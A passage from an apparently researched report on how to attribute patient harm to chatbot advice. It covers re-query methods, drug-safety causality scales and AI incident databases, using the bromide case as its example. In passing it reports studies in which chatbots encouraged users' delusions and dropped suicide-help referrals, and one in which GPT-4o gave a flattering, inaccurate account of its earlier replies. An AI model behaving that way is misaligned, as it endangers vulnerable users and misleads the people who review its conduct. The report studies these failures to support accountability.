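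GPT-4o's average score for harmful behaviour was 12.70 per turn through the API and 7.40 in ChatGPT. It also referred the user to outside help about 40 times as often in ChatGPT. GPT-5 scored 1.95 for harmful behaviour through the API and 2.26 in ChatGPT, a difference that chance could easily explain. OpenAI describes both API models as counterparts of the ones in ChatGPT, but the app can add hidden instructions and safety filters, or pass a sensitive conversation to a different model.

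These are differences between whole conversations. The simulated user responded to whatever the chatbot wrote, so a small early difference could grow. But for GPT-4o, the gap in encouraging delusions was widest at the start and had closed after about 15 turns. That is a problem for anyone using the API to reconstruct a short exchange about a health question.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their GPT-5 results from early October 2025 with results that one of them, Sam Paech, had obtained in mid-August for an earlier project, using the same openings and the same API name. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, but by October the proportions had reversed. OpenAI points the API name at whichever version ChatGPT is currently using, so "GPT-5" without a date is a poor description of what a patient used.

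Newer versions can also be less safe. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The least persistent chatbot kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, and the most persistent through 9.94. For the five chatbots with both an older and a newer version to compare, the newer one always stopped recommending help sooner. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half. Testing the current version could therefore make an earlier one look worse than it was.

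This study also shows why a re-query should continue past the first message. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of the conversations, so an investigator who stopped there would have concluded that the 17 chatbots were practically the same.

### The CHART checklist

The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), a reporting standard for studies that test chatbots on health questions, suits re-queries fairly well. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) present it in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. They had reviewed 137 studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions, and that few printed the raw replies. CHART has 12 items with 39 subitems, which they settled on after two rounds of surveys with 531 participants and three meetings of a 48-member expert panel.

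CHART covers the name and version of the model, who wrote the prompts and how, the number of replies, and the standard for judging them. According to a completed *CHART Checklist*, researchers should state how they accessed the model, the day, month and year of each query, the city and country, and whether they entered each prompt in a separate chat. They should also provide all the chatbot's replies. This last requirement is the most useful for attribution because it prevents an investigator from asking many times and printing only the reply that fits.

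CHART came out in August 2025, the same month as the bromism report, so the patient's doctors could not have followed it. When they describe asking the chatbot again, they do not give the date, exact prompt, number of tries or full reply, so their test would have failed several CHART items.

Researchers who follow CHART may still be unable to report every detail. *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram* describes a study that used 450 chat sessions to put three prompts to five free chatbots in June 2025, yet the researchers list the version of Microsoft's Copilot as "not specified". CHART also lets researchers choose the interface, provided they report it. Nepal and colleagues followed CHART and used the API, and they warn that consumer apps may behave differently. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, which tested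 advice on vegetarian and vegan diets, used the official websites to evaluate the products that people use. Testing through the official website is the better choice for a case like the bromide patient's.

However, a CHART study usually compares a chatbot's reply with good medical advice. A re-query for attribution compares the reply with what the patient says the chatbot told them, so a medically accurate reply can count as a match.

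### How to run a re-query

The experiments and the checklist together suggest a procedure that a hospital team could carry out in a day or two:

1. Take the patient's account first. Write down the question as they remember it, the gist of the reply, the approximate date, the app, whether they paid for it, and whether its memory was on. Do not let the patient watch the re-query, because the new replies could get mixed up with what they remember.
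2. Define a match before opening the chatbot. In the bromide case, "mentions bromide", "offers bromide as something to eat" and "warns against eating it" are separate outcomes, and a reply can meet more than one of them.
3. Prepare several wordings. Keep the patient's own words if they remember them, and ask a colleague who has not heard the allegation to write others from a neutral description of what the patient wanted to know. The bromide set would need questions about food as well as chemistry.
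4. Use the same app and version as the patient, on a new account with memory off. If any of the earlier conversation survives, run a second set of tests that includes it.
5. Fix the number of tries in advance and start a new chat for each. Twenty per wording will usually reveal a common reply. For a rare one, an investigator can run hundreds through the API and a smaller number in the app to see whether the two agree.
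6. Send at least one natural follow-up, such as "Is that safe to eat?" A patient who really wanted to know might have asked the same thing.
7. Have someone who does not know the patient's account sort the replies, then publish all of them with dates, settings and exact prompts.

Typing the same questions into a search engine is also useful. If the first page of results suggests bromide for food, the chatbot may have made little difference, because the patient could have found the same suggestion without it. This helps assess the fifth link, which cannot be assessed from the chatbot's replies alone.

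Asking the chatbot to explain its earlier behaviour is no substitute for any of this. Nicholls and colleagues told their five models that the conversation with Lee had been a test and asked them to assess their own performance. GPT-4o claimed "a consistent effort to anchor the conversation" in mental well-being, but the earlier replies were full of encouragement for the delusion, and another model had written them.

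The report should describe the result as a rate under stated conditions, such as "In 6 of 40 new chats on 3 March, this version named bromide when we asked about salt for food". This supports the claim that the patient's account is plausible, but it does not show that the chatbot "recommended bromide to the patient", and the report should not say so.

### When the model is no longer available

An investigator should first look for a dated version of the model in the developer's API, which may remain available after the app switches to a newer one. In December 2025, Nicholls and colleagues could still test the original May 2024 release of GPT-4o. But that release differed from the more flattering GPT-4o of 2025, so a dated version helps only if it was the one in use when the conversation took place. Some versions are available only briefly. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI withdrew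 one GPT-4o update in April 2025 after about a week of complaints. If someone was harmed that week, an investigator may never be able to test the model they used.

If the relevant version of the chatbot is no longer available, the next best evidence is replies that other people saved at the time. A study that followed CHART and published its full output may include a reply to a similar question from the same month. Other users' exported chats could also help, although their histories and settings are unknown.

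Testing the versions on either side of the missing one can give a wrong estimate of how it behaved. When Moore and colleagues gave the same conversations to several OpenAI models, the share of replies with delusional behaviour was 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% for both of its successors, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 15.6% for the much later GPT-5.4. If GPT-4o had been the missing model, GPT-4.1's rate would have been a good estimate and GPT-4 Turbo's would have been well below the true figure, but an investigator with only those two results could not have known which to trust.

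The current version is the worst substitute because its developer may have corrected the fault that the investigator is looking for, especially after a well-publicised case. Newspapers around the world had covered the bromide story by August 2025, and a model trained since then may warn against eating bromide because of this patient. If no suitable version or saved reply exists, the investigator should report that a re-query was impossible and rely on the patient's account of what the chatbot said.

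## Grading a case with the causality scales of drug safety

Drug-safety reviewers regularly have to judge, on incomplete evidence, how likely it is that a medicine made a particular patient ill. They can't observe what would have happened to that patient without the medicine. To grade the likelihood, specialists in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines in use for harmful effects, have devised causality scales, which are sets of questions or categories applied to a single case. Some of the questions make little sense for a conversation, but the scales have been used and tested for decades, unlike anything designed for chatbots.

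Even for drugs, according to *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Ohta, Ota and Ohta, 2026), assessors in hospitals, companies and regulatory agencies mostly rely on clinical judgement, either alone or with a standard tool such as the Naranjo scale or the WHO-UMC system.

### The ten questions of the Naranjo scale

In 1981, doctors who suspected a drug reaction usually called it definite, probable, possible or doubtful according to general definitions, and they often disagreed. In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981) kept the four labels but based them on ten questions, with each answer worth a fixed number of points.

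| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do earlier reports firmly establish this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it without the drug? | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
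| 7. Did a test find a toxic level of the drug in the blood or another fluid? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Was it worse on a higher dose, or milder on a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted in a similar way to this drug or a similar one before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

"Do not know" always scores 0, and raters also use it when a question does not apply. Totals run from −4 to 13. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

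A score of 6 on the Naranjo scale does not stand for any particular percentage, even though the scale's full name is the Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale. Naranjo and colleagues preferred the scores to the four labels because they saw no evidence that real cases fall into four separate groups. Cases that score 4 and 5, for example, get different labels but are nearly the same.

### The bromide case, scored twice

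The bromide patient's doctors did not publish a causality score, so the scores here are original to this report. The case is scored as two claims, first that bromide caused the psychosis, and second that ChatGPT caused the man to take bromide. For the second claim, the conversation counts as the drug and swallowing the bromide counts as the adverse event.

| Question | Bromide caused the psychosis | ChatGPT caused him to take bromide |
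|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | +1 (doctors have described bromism for a century) | 0 (nothing conclusive) |
| 2. Order of events | +2 (he fell ill after he began using it) | +2 (he recalled consulting ChatGPT first) |
| 3. Stopping | +1 (he recovered, but with an antipsychotic) | 0 (does not apply) |
| 4. Starting again | 0 (nobody tried) | 0 (nobody tried) |
| 5. Other causes | −1, 0 or +2 | −1 (his own reading and plan) |
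| 6. Placebo | 0 (does not apply) | 0 (does not apply) |
| 7. Toxic level | +1 (1700 mg/L in his blood) | 0 (no record of the reply) |
| 8. Effect of dose | 0 (unknown) | 0 (does not apply) |
| 9. Earlier reaction | 0 (none reported) | 0 (none reported) |
| 10. Objective evidence | +1 (hospital staff saw the psychosis) | +1 (the blood test shows he took bromide) |
| Total | 5, 6 or 8 | 2 |

The other nine questions add up to 6 for the bromide, so the result is "probable" however the rater answers the question about other causes. "Do not know" seems the best answer to that question. LiverTox, an online reference on drug-induced liver injury from the US National Institutes of Health, gives detailed instructions for the scale that reserve "no" for cases in which doctors have systematically excluded the alternatives. This man's doctors excluded several, but *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use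 of Artificial Intelligence* records deficiencies of folate and vitamin B12, either of which might affect the mind.

Two other answers are open to dispute. The antipsychotic weakens the case for awarding a point for improvement after stopping, and a patient who improves on a non-specific treatment earns no point under the LiverTox instructions. A rater who withheld that point and also blamed the vitamin deficiencies would score the case 4, which is only "possible".

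The instructions also let a rater answer "yes" to question 4, on starting the drug again, when the link is well known and repeating the exposure would be unethical. Giving this man more bromide to test the link would be unethical, so a generous rater could add 2 points for a test that was never done. With other causes excluded, the total would then be 10, or "definite". Three careful raters could therefore classify the same two-page case report as "possible", "probable" and "definite".

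"Probable" also seems too low for the best-supported part of the case. The man's enormous bromide level earns one point, the same as a slightly toxic level. Naranjo and colleagues defined an adverse drug reaction as harm from a dose used to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and they explicitly excluded accidental poisoning, so even the bromide half of this exercise falls outside the scale's intended use.

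The conversation's score of 2 falls in the "possible" band, and it depends almost entirely on the man's memory. Without his account, there is no evidence that a chat came before the purchase. Question 2 then scores 0, and the total drops to 0, or "doubtful", since people can come across bromide in many other ways. A strict rater might give a 0 even with his account, because LiverTox calls for definitive evidence of the order of events, and the recollection of a man recovering from psychosis is hardly definitive.

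A transcript would settle the order of events, and if it showed a dangerous reply, a rater could treat that as the counterpart of a toxic blood level and add a point. The total would then be 3, which is still "possible". Ruling out the man's other routes to bromide would add more, changing the score on question 5 from −1 to +2 and bringing the total to 6. His search history might rule those out if it showed that he had never looked up bromide before the chat.

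No single piece of chatbot advice could score "definite", however good the records are. Questions 3, 4, 6 and 8 carry 5 of the 13 points, and a case can earn them only if the patient stops the exposure, repeats it, replaces it with a placebo or changes the dose. None of these is possible once someone has read the advice and acted on it, so the highest possible score is 8.

### The WHO-UMC categories

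In the WHO-UMC system, a reviewer reads the whole case and picks the category that fits, without scoring points. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which works with the World Health Organization (WHO) on drug safety, developed the system as a practical tool for single case reports. *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture*, a review of a technique that leaves threads under the skin, summarises the criteria in terms that also suit treatments other than drugs. The last column applies these criteria to Ana's faint.

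| Category | What it takes | Ana's double dose and her faint |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | As for "probable", plus a clear clinical or pharmacological pattern and, where available, a return of the problem on re-exposure | She faints again after another double dose, with a monitor recording the fall in pressure |
| Probable or likely | Reasonable timing, a reasonable response to stopping, and no other likely explanation | Her pressure is very low, recovers as the tablets wear off, and tests find nothing else |
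| Possible | Reasonable timing, but something else could explain it | She faints two hours later, but she also has a stomach bug |
| Unlikely | Poor timing and little else to support a link | She faints seconds after swallowing the tablets |
| Conditional or unclassified | The reviewer needs more data and may still get them | The heart-monitor results are due next week |
| Unassessable or unclassifiable | Too little information to judge | A note reads "fainted, tablets?" and nobody can trace her |

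In the bromide case, the WHO-UMC system rates bromide as a "probable" cause of the psychosis and ChatGPT as a "possible" reason the man took it, much as the Naranjo scale does. Its last two categories, "conditional" and "unassessable", are an advantage in chatbot cases. On the Naranjo scale, a missing answer and an unfavourable one often both score 0, so a total of 2 may reflect weak evidence or hardly any. A WHO-UMC reviewer can call the ChatGPT claim "conditional" if the man might still find his chat, and "unassessable" if the chat is gone and the reviewer does not trust his account.

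The centre's page *Clinical assessment* explains that identifying a safety signal typically takes more than one case, and that its assessors use the Bradford Hill criteria to evaluate a series of cases. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed these criteria in 1965 for judging whether an association is causal. They include how strong the association is and whether different studies find it. Assessors could eventually evaluate chatbot cases in the same two stages, first individually and then as a series.

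### A spoiled rechallenge

A positive rechallenge, in which the problem returns when the patient takes the drug again, is usually the strongest evidence a single patient can provide, but it is rare even for drugs. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of a positive rechallenge in 6,228 (0.4%) of the about 1.48 million side-effect reports that the US Food and Drug Administration released in 2024.

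Ms. A, the patient who believed she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT, had a relapse that looks like a positive rechallenge. On the Naranjo scale, it should be scored 0, for "do not know", rather than 2. LiverTox requires an unequivocal return of the problem after the patient restarts the same drug in a similar dose, but by the time Ms. A relapsed, her medication, her sleep and the model behind ChatGPT had all changed. Pierre and colleagues add that she was now using the chatbot largely as a kind of therapist.

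Naranjo and colleagues advise raters to score every suspected drug in a case separately and to suspect the one with the highest total. Her stimulant, methylphenidate, would score at least as high as ChatGPT. Her doctors withheld it during the first hospital stay and she was taking it again before the relapse, so its use stopped and restarted as her ChatGPT use did. It would also earn the point for earlier reports, because stimulants are a recognised cause of psychosis. However, she had apparently taken methylphenidate before without becoming psychotic, so its score would not establish that it was the cause. Lack of sleep also came shortly before both episodes, but raters cannot score it as a drug.

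Drug researchers face a similar problem, even though they have much better control over the exposure. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient whose depression returned when the dose of a diabetes drug went back up to 7 mg. The case scores 7 on the Naranjo scale. However, the patient had restarted the drug after a two-week break, and the body takes about a week to clear half of it, so roughly a quarter of the earlier amount was still present. The patient's doctors therefore describe the rechallenge as supportive but not confirmatory. A conversation has no half-life, because a user who closes the app for three months still remembers what the chatbot told her, so there is no clean break after which the exposure could begin again.

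### How well raters agree

The main argument for a scale is that different people should reach the same grade. In their original study, Naranjo and colleagues had two physicians and four pharmacists grade 63 suspected reactions from medical journals. Using the general definitions, pairs of raters agreed on 41% to 57% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.21 to 0.37. Six weeks later, the same raters regraded the cases with the scale's ten questions. Agreement rose to between 83% and 92%, and kappa to between 0.69 and 0.86. Agreement stayed high when the researchers shuffled the cases and repeated the test months later.

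These results are impressive, but the cases came from journals such as *The Lancet*, and published cases tend to be better documented than ordinary ones. In a Spanish study that LiverTox summarises, two reviewers graded 225 suspected liver injuries with the Naranjo scale and agreed on only 45% of them, with a kappa of 0.17. With RUCAM, a scale designed for liver injuries, they agreed on 72%, with a kappa of 0.71. A general scale can evidently work badly for a kind of injury its questions do not fit.

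Raters in the 1981 study disagreed most about question 5, on other possible causes, and the pharmacists were more likely than the physicians to answer "do not know". This is a problem for chatbot cases, where that question is usually the hardest and the answer can change the score by up to 3 points.

Ha and colleagues tested the WHO-UMC system more recently. Three experts independently graded 337 pairs of a drug and an adverse event, drawn from 55 American reports, and reached a kappa of 0.762 after two pilot rounds. In the first pilot, with 46 pairs, they missed their target, which included a kappa of at least 0.50. They discussed their disagreements, graded another 42 pairs and reached 0.641. Hospital teams that grade chatbot cases will probably need similar practice. The experts also had an easier mix of cases than chatbot reviewers are likely to get, since they judged about 61% of the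 pairs "unlikely" and only 12% "possible".

The same researchers asked four language models to grade the pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) agreed best with the experts' majority verdict, with a kappa of 0.641. It matched the experts on about nine in ten of the pairs they had called "unlikely" or "certain", but on only 28% of those they had called "possible". It lowered 41% of the "possible" pairs to "unlikely" and raised 32% to "probable". Its F1 score, which combines how many of the cases with a given grade a model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that grade, was 0.293 out of 1 for "possible" and at least 0.79 for each of the other three grades.

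Newer models may well do better, but the grading is difficult partly because "possible" covers cases with incomplete information and competing explanations. Ha and colleagues note that human experts also disagree about this category. Nearly every chatbot case published so far could be placed in it. A second reviewer is therefore less likely to repeat a grade of "possible" than any other grade. A statement that a chatbot "possibly" caused an injury is much more useful to readers if the reviewer also publishes the answers behind it.

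A language model's settings also affect how it grades cases. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) cites work in which adjusting the temperature raised a model's agreement with experts on Naranjo grades from 45% to 72%. Anyone who publishes a model's grade should also name the model and report its settings.

### Where the drug analogy fails

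A conversation has no standard unit of dose. Another doctor knows what it means that Ms. A took 40 mg of methylphenidate a day, but no such unit describes the night she spent with ChatGPT. An assessor can count messages or hours, but one sentence about a salt substitute can do more damage than a year of chat about recipes. Question 8, on whether a larger dose made things worse, has no good answer either, because a longer conversation changes the exposure as well as increasing it. Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-4o's replies became riskier with a longer history.

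A chatbot also responds to the user, whereas a tablet has the same contents whether the patient is calm or manic. This undermines question 2, which gives 2 points if the adverse event came after the drug. A manic man's messages may prompt the chatbot's encouragement before anyone notices his delusion, so the encouragement seems to have come first. The scale cannot record influence in both directions.

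Earlier cases are weaker evidence for chatbots than for drugs. Every 5 mg tablet of a given drug is meant to be identical, so one patient's reaction is evidence about how the next might react, whereas two users of the same chatbot may have read completely different things. Ten good reports of chatbots that encouraged delusions would show that such encouragement can do harm, but not that an eleventh patient's chatbot gave any encouragement.

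The most serious problem is that advice, unlike a drug, has to persuade someone before it can lead to an injury. None of the ten questions deals with reliance, the third of the five links. If the bromide patient had read ChatGPT's reply, dismissed it, and bought bromide a week later because of a post on a diet forum, the case would still score 2, or "possible", even though the reply played no part in his injury. The chat would still have come before the bromide, the blood test would still confirm that he took it, and there would still be another possible cause.

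When grading the link between the advice and the act, a reviewer who uses a drug safety scale should therefore also ask whether the person relied on the advice. The reviewer should not average that grade with the grade for the link between the act and the injury, because strong proof that bromide is poisonous cannot make up for weak proof of what ChatGPT told the man.

### The vaccine method

WHO's method for vaccines suits one-off advice better in some respects, because a vaccine, like advice, cannot be withdrawn once given. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025) describes its four steps. First, the reviewer confirms that the vaccination came before the event and that there is a valid diagnosis. Second, the reviewer uses a checklist to establish whether there is strong evidence for another cause,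 whether there is a known causal link with the vaccine or the way it was given, whether the event fell within the period of raised risk, and whether there is strong evidence against a link. Third, the reviewer applies these answers to a flowchart. Fourth, the reviewer classifies the event as consistent with a causal association, inconsistent with one, indeterminate or unclassifiable.

Two features of the checklist would be worth copying. First, strong evidence for another cause ends the assessment at once, so reviewers have to look for confounders before they build a case against the product. Second, the checklist separates faults in the vaccine from errors in prescribing, preparing or injecting it. A chatbot version could separate a dangerous reply from a sound reply that the user misread, such as when Ana's chatbot tells her to skip the tablet and she takes two.

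Applied to chatbots, the method would be weakest at its test for a known link. In the version that Abate and colleagues used, a case can pass on published evidence, but biological plausibility alone is enough to reach the question of timing. Biology limits which vaccine injuries are plausible, whereas a chatbot could plausibly say almost anything, so nearly every chatbot case would pass. The timing question would also exclude few cases. Studies of large populations can show in which days after a vaccination an illness becomes more common, but nobody has worked out such a period for conversations. Applied cautiously, the method would probably give the bromide patient's chat a fair grade of "indeterminate".

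Abate and colleagues tested the method with two older language models on 150 reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. GPT-3.5 agreed with a human expert in 71% of cases but followed the method's instructions in only 34%. Agreement with the expert therefore doesn't prove that a model, or a human reviewer, has worked through the method's questions.

### Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods replace fixed points with probabilities, so strong evidence can count for more than weak evidence. Take the step from Ana's double dose to her faint. The invented fainting rates used earlier make the odds at least 2 to 1 that the second tablet was responsible. Suppose the ambulance crew measured a very low blood pressure, and that this is six times as common in faints caused by the tablets as in other faints. The odds become 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. Now suppose Ana had also fainted twice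 the year before on her normal dose, and that such a history is only a quarter as common in faints caused by the tablets. The odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. (Multiplying in this way assumes that the two findings are independent of each other once the cause is known.)

The calculation needs a starting figure, and there isn't one for the step from conversation to act. Nobody knows how many people with the bromide patient's plan would have ended up with sodium bromide without a chatbot. An investigator can guess, and a guess that readers can see and change is better than one hidden in the word "possible". But a result based on that guess, such as "63%", would look far more precise than it was.

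Drug-safety centres can train a model on past expert judgements. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, that the centre in Porto has used since 2018. It draws on more than 12 years of reports and expert grades. In one example, a 50-year-old man developed hives on the day he took the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. He stopped the drug, took a steroid and recovered within a day. The network gave an 83.15% probability that the expert would grade the case "probable".

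The 83% is a forecast of the expert's opinion, not the probability that the antibiotic caused the hives. Algarvio and colleagues acknowledge that the network will reproduce any bias the expert has. They report that the expert agreed with 71.4% of the network's "definitive" grades and 87.3% of its "probable" ones, and that the network's errors were always one level too low. The claim about errors seems inconsistent with the 71.4% figure, because "definitive" is the top grade, so any "definitive" grade the expert rejected must have been too high.

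A similar network for chatbot injuries would need hundreds of cases that experts had already graded. No such collection exists, and if reviewers built one from today's case reports, the network would mostly reflect how those reviewers treat missing transcripts.

### Scales designed for chatbot harm

No published scale appears to exist yet for grading whether a chatbot conversation caused one person's injury. Several recent tools are similar, but each measures something else.

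*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a vocabulary for bad outcomes that follow the use of chatbots and similar systems. It sorts them along five axes: the type of problem, the presumed mechanism, the severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. It explicitly does not assume causation, and it criticises the label "AI-induced psychosis" for implying more than the evidence supports. The five axes would make a good form for collecting cases consistently, but a reviewer would still have to judge cause another way. The axis for presumed mechanism could also tempt people to fill in an explanation before testing it.

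Bergson and colleagues came closer to judging individual cases. They sorted 73 people whose psychiatric records mentioned AI into 28 with "AI psychosis", 28 whose psychosis merely had AI-related content and 17 with neutral interactions. Their raters agreed 86.1% of the time, which is encouraging for such a difficult distinction, although raw agreement does not correct for chance. The categories describe the part AI played in the illness, but not how sure anyone is that it played that part.

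Other tools grade the chatbot's side of the conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, a language model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions, such as playing along with delusional beliefs, and picks out the passages that support each score. These scores are the closest equivalent to a blood level for conversations and could supply the answer to question 7 on an adapted Naranjo scale. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* ranks the harm a wrong answer could do if a physician received it, from none to death. Both tools can show that a reply was dangerous, but not whether anyone acted on it.

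*Identifying, Monitoring, and Reporting Adverse Events in Digital Mental Health* (Gomez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) offers British researchers a minimum standard, called AVERT, for clinical trials of mental health apps and similar products. A trial's comparison group shows how often people get worse without the product, which a case report cannot show, but most people hurt after talking to a general-purpose chatbot are not in a trial.

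The closest older parallel is psychotherapy, which also works through conversation and has been practiced for more than a century. Its record suggests that a good scale will be hard to make. *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents* (2025) reports that estimates of unwanted effects range from 3% to over 50% of patients, depending on the definition and method, and that the field still lacks standard tools for assessing them.

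The liver scale is a more hopeful precedent, because questions written for one kind of injury produced much better agreement than general ones. A chatbot scale could keep Naranjo's questions about the order of events, other causes and objective evidence. It could replace those about placebos and doses with questions about whether a record shows the chatbot's reply, whether the user said at the time that they were acting on it, and what the user had done in the same situation before. Its designers would have to test it on cases they had not seen, with raters who had no part in writing it.

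## Incident databases and the news reports behind them

Drug-safety reviewers can consult a patient's medical records, but most people who hear that a chatbot hurt someone have only a news story or an entry in an incident database (a public collection of reported AI harms). Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, maintained by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy. Both take most of their material from the news, so an entry is rarely better than the reporting behind it. In the bromide case, the entry was worse than the reporting.

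### How an allegation enters the AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Human editors then decide whether it describes an incident, meaning an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated". The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists what editors should look for: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, some harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the essential facts. To judge the causal role, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They usually have only public reports on which to base this counterfactual judgment.

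Suppose a local newspaper reports that Ana, the invented patient who took a double dose, blames a chatbot for her fall. Her case would probably qualify as an incident. It would not if she had read the reply and ignored it, because the guide usually treats a wrong answer that nobody relied on as a product error or an "issue", a potential harm that has not yet occurred. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that reports of such issues had piled up in the review queue because they did not fit the definition of an incident.

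Unlike the drug-safety scales, the guide tells editors to look for reliance in chatbot cases, but its standard of proof is low. Editors should prefer court filings and official investigations to news articles, but they can admit a case without a transcript or a medical record, so Ana's account in one newspaper article would be enough.

Editors should include a word such as "reportedly" or "allegedly" in the title if a claim comes from a source's allegation or a pending lawsuit. The title can state an event directly if the company admits it or a court or regulator makes a formal finding. A claim settled without an admission remains "alleged". This system is sensible, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence for an allegation is, since "allegedly" covers both a patient's vague memory and a lawsuit with a thousand pages of chat attached.

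When a second outlet covers the same event, editors add its article to the existing entry. A later lawsuit about Ana's fall would go there too. If another patient fell after similar advice from the same chatbot, editors could file that as a "variant", a separate event involving the same system, with similar causes and harm.

### How the OECD monitor sorts the news

The OECD uses language models for most of this work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

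1. A news-monitoring service groups articles about the same event and passes on the groups that concern AI.
2. One model discards events that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated.
3. The models label each article separately in the same way, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and other details from three articles by different outlets.
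5. Software finds the ten existing events with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Taken literally, this requires the AI to have actually led to the harm, which is a stronger claim than the AI Incident Database makes. The models cannot check this, because their only input is what journalists wrote. The majority vote in step 3 does not help much, since ten outlets that rewrite one agency story produce ten votes from a single source.

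The OECD's published method has no step for marking a claim as an allegation. A summary may repeat an "allegedly" from the articles, but otherwise the reader has only a general disclaimer that the OECD does not verify the information. The same disclaimer applies to every entry, regardless of how well documented it is.

The monitor can also fail to merge reports of the same death, counting it as several incidents. It collects articles for four days after an event, and later ones are likely to become separate events. Chatbot cases often return to the news months afterwards, when a family sues or a court rules.

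The OECD has also developed a common reporting framework, which its *AI Incidents* presents as a way to make reports consistent across countries. The monitor already takes some of its fields from this framework, including the title, summary, country, industry and affected stakeholders. These fields describe what happened and to whom, but not the evidence that the AI caused it. The OECD is working on a way for people to submit incidents under the framework, and it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Those additions would help because a court or regulator has at least examined some evidence.

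### The CSET test

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed a more explicit causal test. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements: an entity, such as a person; actual or potential harm to that entity; an AI system; and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The AI need not be the only cause, but there must be a clear chain of events, and the harm would not have occurred if the system had "not been involved or behaved in a different way".

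Two accidents illustrate the test. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI played no part in the crash, so this was not an AI harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's AI had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised this one too late, so her death was an AI harm.

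The word "or" in the CSET test matters for chatbots because a case can pass if either the chatbot's absence or a different reply would have prevented the harm. If the bromide patient would have found bromide through a search engine anyway, the chatbot's absence would not have prevented his injury, but a clear warning in its reply might have. His case could then pass the test even though the attribution failed.

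Between June 2022 and June 2024, CSET applied a taxonomy based on this framework to nearly 300 entries in the AI Incident Database. It then discontinued the work, more than a year before the bromide case appeared. Two annotators classified each incident independently, according to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. This reduces errors from careless reading, but both annotators relied on the same reports.

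### What happened to the bromide case

According to the AI Incident Database's description of *Incident 1166*, ChatGPT "allegedly suggested bromide as a chloride substitute without safety warnings". The medical report describes the lack of a warning in the doctors' own later test of ChatGPT, not in the patient's chat.

The entry also omits the remark about cleaning. The origin of that remark is unclear, but it is the only hint of a warning in the patient's story. The database therefore reports that the conversation included no warning, when it may have included one. The word "allegedly" does not correct this, because nobody in the medical report alleges that the patient's chat lacked a warning.

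Some journalists made the same mistake. The Jerusalem Post states as fact that ChatGPT suggested sodium bromide to the man "without specific health warnings", though it later quotes the doctors as saying they will never know with certainty what reply he received. By contrast, The Guardian's *Man develops rare condition after ChatGPT query over stopping eating salt* (2025) quotes the remark about cleaning, explains that the doctors could not see the chat, and describes their test separately.

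The Guardian's article and an abridged copy of the medical report are attached to the database entry, so the editors had a correct version. Under the current guide, which is newer than the entry, editors are supposed to reread the title and description against the main source before publishing. That check would probably have caught the error.

The entry also differs from the medical report in other ways. It lists the man's vitamin deficiencies as part of the harm, although they are a possible alternative cause of his psychosis. It names "ChatGPT users" among the harmed parties, although the report describes one patient. An editor's note cites the doctors for dating his hospital stay to 2024, but they published no date. It is unclear whether the word "reportedly" earlier in the entry's title also applies to its last words, "Leading to Bromism and Hospitalization".

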